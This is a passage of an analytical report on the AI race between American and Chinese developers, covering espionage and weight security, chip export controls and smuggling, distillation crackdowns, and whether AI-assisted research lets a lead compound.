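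There is no public evidence that the files helped any Chinese developer. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he never used them, transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defense lawyer has an obvious motive to say this, but Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling that Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* covers. The case is good evidence that one employee could copy secrets for nearly a year, but it gives very little support to the claim that espionage has shortened the American lead.

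### Intrusions and leaks

In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 code repositories from the French developer Mistral. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the roughly five gigabytes included code for training, fine-tuning and testing models, and that the hackers wanted about $25,000. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had tampered with its software development kits but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. PixelMind AI, a news aggregator, reports that the same campaign reached two OpenAI employees' computers. A 2023 intrusion at OpenAI may have revealed more about methods. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal discussion forum and taken details of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

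Companies also lose secrets by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of source code for its coding agent, Claude Code, because of a packaging error. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source* (2026) lists this leak together with "model theft" by Chinese companies, but the alleged theft was distillation through large networks of accounts and did not involve taking Claude's weights.

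Weights have leaked from other developers. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online after the company shared it with approved researchers, and in January 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer posted an early Mistral model. Neither leak involved a break-in or a frontier model.

### How well are the weights protected?

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), also from RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues divide attackers into five classes and define a security level (SL) for each. A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers in the matching class and any weaker ones.

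| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority |

The report describes 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 attack methods. The 20 experts they consulted rated methods that target people, such as recruiting an employee or drawing one into conversation, as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

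Weights are easier to guard than ideas, partly because the files are so large. A file as large as Kimi K3's weights, about 1.4 terabytes, takes 31 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, it takes 130 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice. This limit doesn't protect ideas that a researcher can explain in conversation.

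Companies don't publish the security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk from the AI safety group FAR.AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have the basic measures for protecting methods, which correspond to the lowest two levels. SL5 appears to be years away. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for it in 2028 or 2029 and starts with the buildings, hardware and staffing that take longest to arrange. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes sites with one-way data links, few outside connections and software that rarely changes. Until developers have security like this, a determined state could probably steal a frontier model.

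Strict security also shortens the lead by slowing the leader's own research. At the highest security levels, developers may have to isolate their facilities, vet staff intensively and restrict travel, remote work and conversation between teams. If these rules slowed research by 10%, the leader would lose about 1.2 months of progress every year. That loss might be worth accepting to protect weights that would save a rival eight months, but not to protect a method that the rival is about to discover.

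### The atomic bomb and the stealth fighter

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet engineers copied it closely. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the project a year or two. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage.

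Espionage is estimated to have saved the Soviet bomb project only one or two years, because its scientists could have designed a bomb themselves. In September 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American one. Even with stolen documents, they still had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. Saving one or two years would have cut a lag of five or six years by between a fifth and a third. The same fraction of a nine-month lag in AI would be two or three months.

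Stolen designs may be much less useful for copying modern weapons than older ones. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) dispute the common view that a latecomer can catch up cheaply by using the leader's research. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters despite modern communications and cyber-espionage. They attribute this to weapons becoming far more complex, so that an imitator needs a whole industry of specialized suppliers and engineers. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) gives their example of jet engines, where even a 0.1% chance of failure is too high for a fighter with only one engine.

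Much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning engineers learn it by practice and can't fully explain it. The Gillis, writing in War on the Rocks, quote former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated the article in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal. Other work suggests the barrier may be temporary. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2014) attributes China's better weapons to foreign technology, some of it stolen, combined with rapidly improving factories. On this view, a country gets more out of stolen designs as its own industry improves. CNAS, a Washington think tank, likewise warned in 2019 that China might match American technology, which the Soviet Union could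 never do.

Someone who steals model weights has the finished product and can copy it for free, whereas someone who steals a bomb or fighter design still has to build the weapon. Companies around the world already run models they didn't train, using weights that developers have published. A stolen model might need adapting if its owner had built it for unusual chips, but that is ordinary engineering work. A state that wanted the model for hacking would also need far fewer chips than a company serving millions of customers.

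Methods fit the two historical cases more closely. A compact idea is like the bomb design, because a competent team can use it as soon as it has the materials, which in AI means chips. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is more like a jet engine, because a newcomer with a stolen copy might never get it to work well. But DeepSeek and Moonshot already train very large models and regularly adapt each other's published designs, so the need for tacit skill would protect American methods from them much less than it protected the stealth fighter.

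### Why the lag can't show whether theft happened

Successful spies leave little public evidence, and the cases that reach court are probably the clumsier ones. It is tempting to look for theft in the lag itself, but a short lag has too many possible causes. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% belief that a developer has stolen important secrets. A lag of four months or less would occur 60% of the time if it had, and 40% of the time if it hadn't, because efficient training and distillation also shorten lags. Seeing such a lag should raise the analyst's belief only to

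(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 27%

A longer lag would lower it to 14%. These probabilities are invented, but the result will be similar whenever a short lag is nearly as likely without theft as with it. Another reason a long lag is weak evidence is that an intelligence agency might use a stolen model in secret, which would not improve the country's public models.

Because the weights of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are public, American developers can compare them with the weights of their own models and would easily recognize a lightly modified copy. It is therefore unlikely that either model is a stolen one under a new name. The comparison wouldn't reveal whether a model had been trained on the outputs of a stolen one, or with a stolen training method.

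Even a proven theft may not explain a model's performance. The law firm Beck Reed Riden, discussing the xAI lawsuits in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, doubts that anyone could trace a particular ability to a particular piece of stolen code without the accused company's training data, weights and development history. An American court can order OpenAI to hand those over, but it would have a much harder time getting them from a company in Beijing.

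## Does a larger supply of chips let the leader pull away?

Copied methods, distilled answers and even stolen weights are of little use without chips, and the United States has many more chips than China. Since October 2022 the US government has tried to widen that gap by restricting exports to China. On most measures the American lead has stayed roughly steady since early 2025, although it should have grown if computing power decides who leads. This could mean that the restrictions don't work or that they work slowly.

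### Where a shortage appears first

A developer needs chips for the main training run, for the experiments researchers use to decide what goes into that run, and for serving users. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, with 5,000 training its next model, 3,000 running experiments and 2,000 serving users. If user demand doubles, the company can either turn away half the requests or move 2,000 chips from training, which would stretch a ten-week run to almost 17 weeks.

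When chips run short, developers usually turn users away first, because that is quick and easy to reverse. Chris McGuire points out for the Council on Foreign Relations that Moonshot ran short of chips to serve users after announcing Kimi K3, and that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers. Both companies had just released their strongest models. Cutting experiments does harm that outsiders can't see until months later, when the developer has fewer tested ideas for its next model. Most developers will protect the main training run for as long as they can.

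A country that can't buy the latest chips also falls behind faster in running AI models than in training them. Running AI agents depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, as well as on arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### How much computing power each country has

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, so a million Google chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

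In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*).

Other estimates differ, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025 and falling, but it left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* included both and estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 20 million, or about 14%. A second ChinaTalk estimate started from what Chinese companies would need for their work and reached almost the same figure. The two analysts hadn't shared their numbers, though the second acknowledges a lot of guesswork. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis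 that also puts the Chinese share at 14%. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that its Chinese data cover only verified systems and should be read as a lower bound.

| Estimate | What it counts for China | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, October 2025 | Verified systems | 14% | 74% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% | Not given |
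| ChinaTalk | Owned, smuggled and rented chips | 14% (range 9% to 24%) | Not given |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips that ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% | 72% |

Growth matters as much as the current ratio. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official Chinese figure of 788 exaflops in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s, which is far below ChinaTalk's estimate and probably incomplete. It also cites a forecast by the research company IDC that Chinese capacity would rise from 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025 to 2,782 by 2028, or about 39% a year. If both growth rates hold, China's share of global computing power will shrink.

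American companies also have far more money to spend. In February 2025, Alibaba said it would invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon was then planning to spend about $100 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less income to spend on chips.

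### What the controls stopped and what they allowed

In October 2022 the US government barred exports of advanced chipmaking tools and Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and H100, to China. Nvidia then designed the H800 for China, which matched the H100's speed at arithmetic but had slower links between chips. In October 2023 the government barred the H800 too, and Nvidia followed with the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has plenty of memory, so it is well suited to running models for users. The government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with more memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained barred.

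Some of the shortage is China's own choice. In 2025 Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to help Chinese chipmakers.

For four years, the export controls restricted where chips could be shipped but mostly not who could use them remotely, so a Chinese developer could legally rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia that it couldn't import. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) explains that since November 19, 2026, anyone shipping American chips to a data center outside the United States has needed an export license if the center provides customers from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s or 330 B200s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

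The limit is low for training a frontier model. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for 54 days to train V3, and 750 similar chips would take about five months. If Kimi K3's main run took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, a rough estimate based on K2's training data, and each chip ran at the speed of DeepSeek's, 750 chips would need

(9.7 × 10^24) / (750 × 3.4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.8 × 10^7 seconds

or more than 14 months. A developer might spread its experiments and its users across several small data centers, each below the limit. Splitting one large training run that way is much harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

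### Can Huawei fill the gap?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, plans to release the Ascend 950 in 2026 and the Ascend 960 in late 2027, according to its September 2025 roadmap. The 950 would perform about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which came out in 2022. The 960 would match the H100.

Quantity is a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, very fast memory stacked next to the processor, and the United States has restricted exports of this memory to China since December 2024. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year, Huawei could produce 50% more in 2028 than in 2026 and still drop from 4% to about 1% of Nvidia's output.

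Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. For training, this comparison may be more informative than national totals, because a country can't easily train one model across many small data centers.

Chinese chips are still gaining market share in China. WireScreen, a business-intelligence company, estimates that they made up 41% of the AI-server chips shipped there in 2025. But of the 22 notable models it counts as built entirely in China by 2025, developers trained only two on Chinese chips. Meituan has since trained a large model on Chinese chips, and Alibaba plans to use them to train its next one. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thinks Chinese chips can handle some model serving but that frontier training needs the most advanced processors, according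 to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

### Smuggled and rented chips

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. In a Bloomberg interview summarized by EconoTimes, a researcher also put the smuggled share at roughly a third, with the rest split about evenly between Chinese-made chips and legal imports.

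Trade records support part of this estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At an assumed $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 107,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of Epoch AI's median estimate. The rest of the estimate relies on other evidence, including indictments and news reports. Epoch AI notes that its figure is somewhat higher than those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, though the ranges overlap.

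Smuggling seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025. The decline may be real, or smugglers may have become better at hiding shipments. Prices for controlled chips inside China have risen, which fits a real decline.

Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers don't publish the figure, if they track it at all. Rented chips don't appear in estimates of what a country owns or imports, so a developer may have much more computing power than national figures suggest. KIberblick cites a report by the technology news site The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

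### Have DeepSeek and Moonshot already disproved the prediction?

DeepSeek and Moonshot built strong models while the controls were in force, and the best-known of these depended on American chips as well as efficiency. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) credits the narrowing gap to efficiency. But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, and Moonshot used chips abroad for K3. US officials allege that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells, and McGuire notes that DeepSeek named the chips it used in its paper on V3 but not in its report on V4. Many people take these models as evidence that the controls don't matter. If the allegation about V4 is right, though, all three models were built with chips that the controls failed to keep from Chinese labs, so they are weak evidence of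 what would happen under controls without those gaps.

Computing power predicts the size of the lag fairly well. The leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a sevenfold disadvantage in chips corresponds to a lag of almost nine months (ln 7.2 / ln 15 years). Epoch AI's average for the Chinese lag is seven months.

Chip supply predicts the trend in the lag less well. Chinese companies' share of the world's chips was falling by the end of 2025, yet their lag had not clearly grown. Smuggled and rented chips may have made up the difference, or the followers may have gained from better algorithms and distillation. The effect of export controls is easier to judge when the main ways around them close, and both renting chips and distillation became harder in the fall of 2026.

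### The Reuters report of November 26

Reuters described the first effects in a report based on anonymous sources, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two people said Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November but had fallen behind. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new rule on overseas computing could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

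Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. K3 came out in July 2026, so the delay would push Kimi K4 from early 2027 to around the middle of that year. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), which covers the same Reuters story, says Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on chips rented abroad. The company is looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Moving to Europe wouldn't exempt it from the rule, which applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) adds that Moonshot recently canceled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center.

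A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation had already slowed that company's work too, and that it had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. According to KIberblick's account of The Information's reporting, OpenAI and Anthropic have since September stepped up their efforts to prevent distillation. They give suspicious requests worse answers or pass them to weaker models, and Chinese researchers suspect that they also hide watermarks in the text.

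The timing partly separates the two causes. The overseas rule took effect on November 19, when GLM-5.5 was already late or about to be, so it can hardly explain why Z.ai missed its November date. The chip restrictions matter for the forecasts of further delay, though Moonshot's forecast applies to a complete cutoff, which hasn't happened. Developers also miss release dates for ordinary reasons. Z.ai published a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week, and says a new design lets its 750 billion parameters match models three or four times the size.

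Other companies have acknowledged problems publicly. According to EconoTimes, Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous growth rate in 2028. These statements are better evidence of a shortage than anonymous remarks, although the controls are also a convenient explanation to give investors.

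### Where "nine months behind" comes from

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) ran a day after the Reuters story, under a headline that put the possible lag at up to nine months and listed export controls first among the causes. The nine-month figure is not an estimate of the effect of chip controls.

In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if American companies stopped distillation entirely. They made the estimate before the overseas rule took effect, and it covers only the effect of ending distillation. KIberblick traces the estimate to The Information, probably to the article *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. The News International repeats the numbers and the condition without naming a source.

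By this estimate, distillation is therefore worth three to six months, which is in the upper part of the one-to-five-month range consistent with the compute figures, or slightly above it. DeepSeek's staff know better than outsiders how much they rely on American models, but their view is public only in a secondhand summary that gives no method. The condition also has not been met, since The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers have switched to Google's models.

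### Why the effect might come late

A chip works for years after its buyer loses access to new ones. A developer with enough Nvidia chips to train K3 in 2026 can train another model of that size in 2028. Its disadvantage still grows, because the leader keeps adding chips. At the current pace of sales, half of the world's AI computing power will always be less than about nine months old.

The table starts from a seven-to-one American advantage. It assumes that American capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and that both countries use the same share of their chips for training. The formula above converts the ratio to a lag.

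| Growth of Chinese capacity | Ratio after 1 year | Ratio after 2 years | Predicted lag after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 9 months |
| 39% a year (IDC's forecast) | 13 to 1 | 23 to 1 | 14 months |
| None | 18 to 1 | 45 to 1 | 17 months |

Even a complete stop would add only about four months to the lag each year. IDC's forecast implies about two and a half months a year. McGuire predicts that closing the loopholes would produce a lead of years, but chips alone would take several years to do that. It could happen sooner if Chinese developers also lost access to distillation or if the American lead began to compound.

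Chinese developers can hide a chip shortage for a while by putting more of their chips into training, since they have fewer users to serve, but they eventually run out of chips to switch. If a company already uses 60% of its chips for training, switching the rest would add at most two-thirds more training compute, a one-time gain of a little over two months. The company would then have no chips left for experiments or customers, and would lose the income that pays for new chips.

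Supporters of the controls can use the delay argument to explain away any result. Every year since 2022, they have been able to say that the effect was still to come and cite new loopholes as the reason. The argument is useful only if they say when the effect should appear.

### What to watch in 2027

The end of the 90-day period in mid-February 2027 allows a test. Models released before then will mostly have been trained on chips that developers already had or could still rent. The best test is therefore the release-day lag of the first Chinese flagship models whose main training runs begin after that date. Those models would probably appear in the second half of 2027.

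If the controls don't bind, those models should be less than six months behind the American frontier on the ECI, as Kimi K3 was, and Moonshot should keep to its six-month interval. If the controls bind late, the lag should be nine months or more and the intervals should be longer. A lag between six and nine months would be weak evidence either way, because release-day lags vary by a couple of months.

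A longer lag could also come from the crackdown on distillation, but comparing developers would help tell the two causes apart. Losing access to American models' answers would hurt all of them, while the overseas chip rule should hurt Moonshot most. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data center, which uses Chinese chips, and Sun thinks DeepSeek may be better placed because of its efficient designs and its experience with Huawei's hardware. Distillation is the likelier cause if all three slip by a similar amount, and the chip rule is likelier if Moonshot falls behind the other two. A short lag would count against the controls only if Moonshot had lost its chips abroad, so analysts will also need to find out how many licenses Washington granted.

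## Could AI that does AI research make a lead compound?

Chips widen a lead slowly, but AI might widen it faster. Developers already use their models to write training code, run experiments and analyze the results, so a better model speeds up work on its successor. The leading company has the best AI for this work, so on this argument it improves its models faster than its rivals do, and its lead compounds.

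### Same path, same lag

A follower can use AI for research too. If its models help it as much as the leader's did at the same level, its lag in months stays the same and only the gap in capability grows. If some measure of capability, such as the time horizon, doubles every D months, a follower L months behind trails by a factor of

2^(L/D)

A developer with a six-month lead is ahead by a factor of 1.4 if doubling takes 12 months, and by a factor of 4 if it takes three. A lead can therefore become much more valuable without getting longer.

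The lag in months lengthens only if the follower gets through each stage more slowly than the leader did, and even then the change takes time to show. Suppose both sides gain 14 points a year and the follower is six months, or 7 points, behind. If the leader then doubles its pace and the follower doesn't, the follower spends the next six months passing through levels that the leader reached before it sped up. The lag therefore stays at six months during that time, while the score gap doubles to 14 points. After a year, the lag is nine months and the gap is 21 points.

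### When feedback outruns leaks

A simple equation shows what the argument needs. Let G be the score gap in points. It changes at the rate

dG/dt = d + (c − m)G

Here d is the number of points a year that the leader gains on the follower from its advantage in inputs such as chips and money. The feedback from being ahead, c, is the number of extra points a year that the leader gains for each point of its lead. The leak rate, m, is the number of points a year that the follower gains for each point of that lead, through published papers, distillation, open weights and staff who change jobs. If m is larger than c, the lead settles at d/(m − c). Otherwise it grows without limit.

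The table uses invented numbers, with d = 6, m = 1 and a starting gap of 6 points.

| Feedback (c) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 14.0 | 23.7 | 35.6 | None |

Moderate feedback doubles the gap to 12 points but doesn't make it grow without limit. Doubling d with no feedback would also take the gap to 12 points. Near the threshold, though, small changes have large effects. With c at 0.5, cutting the leak rate from 1 to 0.6 raises the ceiling from 12 points to 60.

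The equation is only an illustration. It treats c, d and m as constants, although all three change. It includes only one leader and one follower. It also leaves out the time staff need to learn to use a new model before it can speed up research, and any limit from scarce chips or from ideas running out.

It also measures the gap in points instead of months. If AI's help depends only on how good a developer's own model is, the follower will get the same help when it reaches the same level. The time lag then grows only while d is larger than mG, meaning the follower loses more from having fewer inputs than it gains from leaks. If the leader in the last row of the table starts out gaining 14 points a year, the gap grows from 6 points to 14 after one year, but the lag shrinks from about seven months to four and a half, because the leader now covers 14 points in less than five months. For the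 lag itself to compound, the leader needs an advantage that the follower won't get by reaching the same level later. Customer revenue is one example, if the best model attracts most customers and the income buys more chips.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Most of the evidence on feedback comes from Anthropic, and it measures three different things. Activity is how much of the work AI does, speed is how much sooner people finish their work, and progress, the one the equation uses, is how much faster the models improve.

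The most striking figures measure activity. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), an article on the company's securities filing, reports that engineers' daily code output in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

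Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to convert activity into speed. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If a researcher spent a share β of the working day on coding before AI, and nothing else got faster, then total output rises by a factor of

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code. With half the day spent on coding, that is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Research also needs chips for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't supply those, so the overall speedup is smaller. Using another researcher's estimate of how much chips matter, Kwa gets about 1.8.

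The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. But AI often writes longer programs than people do, and people now ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write. Correcting for length alone lowers the 2.8 to about two. For the later 45-fold increase, the formula gives 6.7, but it is much less reliable for increases that large. If coding can't easily substitute for other research work, the answer could be 3.7. The increase also jumped from eightfold to 45-fold in one quarter. Even allowing for the different baselines, longer or less useful code is a more natural explanation for that than a matching jump in research.

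Controlled studies measure speed more directly. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do tasks with or without AI, chosen at random. AI made them about 20% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster. Newer models seem to speed developers up, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. METR's follow-up trial probably underestimates the speedup, since it missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, mainly because developers had come to expect more from AI. Neither trial measured research at a frontier AI developer.

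Surveys have the opposite weakness, because people tend to overestimate the help they get. In METR's survey of AI users, published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speedup very unlikely. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report also gave little weight to the company's staff survey, citing its sample size and how it framed the questions.

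### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on progress. A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's summary of the assessment in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

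The main public evidence is a trend line on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes models the company hasn't released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, either because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier pace or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

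Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research. Investors like rapid progress, and Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a doubling of progress caused by AI is a warning threshold in its safety policy. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the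 company had already crossed its threshold in July.

The timing of the acceleration is also open to dispute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that results for the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a 1.63-fold increase in pace also fits well. A lasting increase in pace would keep widening a lead, while a one-time jump from building a much larger model would widen it only once.

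In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistants for that. Anthropic's public models show no such change until late 2025. That acceleration could therefore have come from large-scale reasoning training, a year after OpenAI's. METR's redacted evidence may be enough to answer this objection, but the published evidence isn't.

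### Are developers moving apart?

If feedback were already strong, the leading companies should be widening their lead over the rest. The table uses Epoch AI's ECI scores for released models to show how many points each developer's best score rose in each of two 12-month periods ending in July.

| Developer | 2024–2025 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13.0 | 19.5 |
| OpenAI | 18.7 | 14.2 |
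| Google | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Meta | 4.1 | 21.3 |
| Moonshot | No data | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek | 17.4 | 12.4 |
| Alibaba | 19.4 | 8.8 |
| Best American score | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| Best Chinese score | 19.4 | 12.6 |

The rates differ, but not in the way compounding would predict. Meta gained the most in the second year, but it started 14 points behind the best American score and was still eight points behind at the end. Anthropic's rate rose by half, but it also started the year behind, and its gain was only slightly larger than OpenAI's the year before. The best American score rose a little less in the second year than in the first. This fits nostalgebraist's account better than a feedback loop across the whole American frontier, although the table leaves out unreleased models, where METR saw part of the acceleration.

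Single releases also change these figures a lot. Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max on August 2, and counting it would raise the company's gain from 8.8 points to almost 12.

The best American score's lead over the best Chinese score grew from about three points to five in the second year, but the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score alone is large enough to account for that change. The divergence between OpenAI and Anthropic depends on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found the two companies on nearly the same path, with Moonshot on course to overtake Anthropic in February 2027.

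OpenAI lost first place on the ECI to Anthropic in June 2026 but later regained it, which would have been hard if leads compounded strongly.

Revenue may have done more to widen leads so far than AI research assistance has. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Revenue pays for chips, and a follower can't earn that revenue later if the customers have already gone elsewhere.

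### A rough estimate of the feedback

METR's figures allow a rough calculation of c. Suppose a developer improves its models k times as fast as a year ago, and AI accounts for a share f of the increase. Counting in units of the old yearly progress, AI has added f(k − 1) to the pace, while the models have improved by about k. The feedback per year is therefore

c ≈ f(1 − 1/k)

With k = 1.9 and f = 0.8, this comes to 0.38. METR's alternative values for k, from 1.1 to 2.9, give 0.07 to 0.52. If nearly all of AI's help came in the last six months, c would be about twice as large, because the models improved less over that time. If nostalgebraist is right, f is much lower than 0.8 and c is close to zero.

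Nobody has measured m. But American developers have had more chips throughout, and Chinese developers' lag has stayed roughly steady since early 2025, which suggests that leaks have so far outweighed feedback. That could change, because OpenAI and Anthropic are making distillation harder, and Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Both steps lower m while c is probably rising.

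### What help do followers get?

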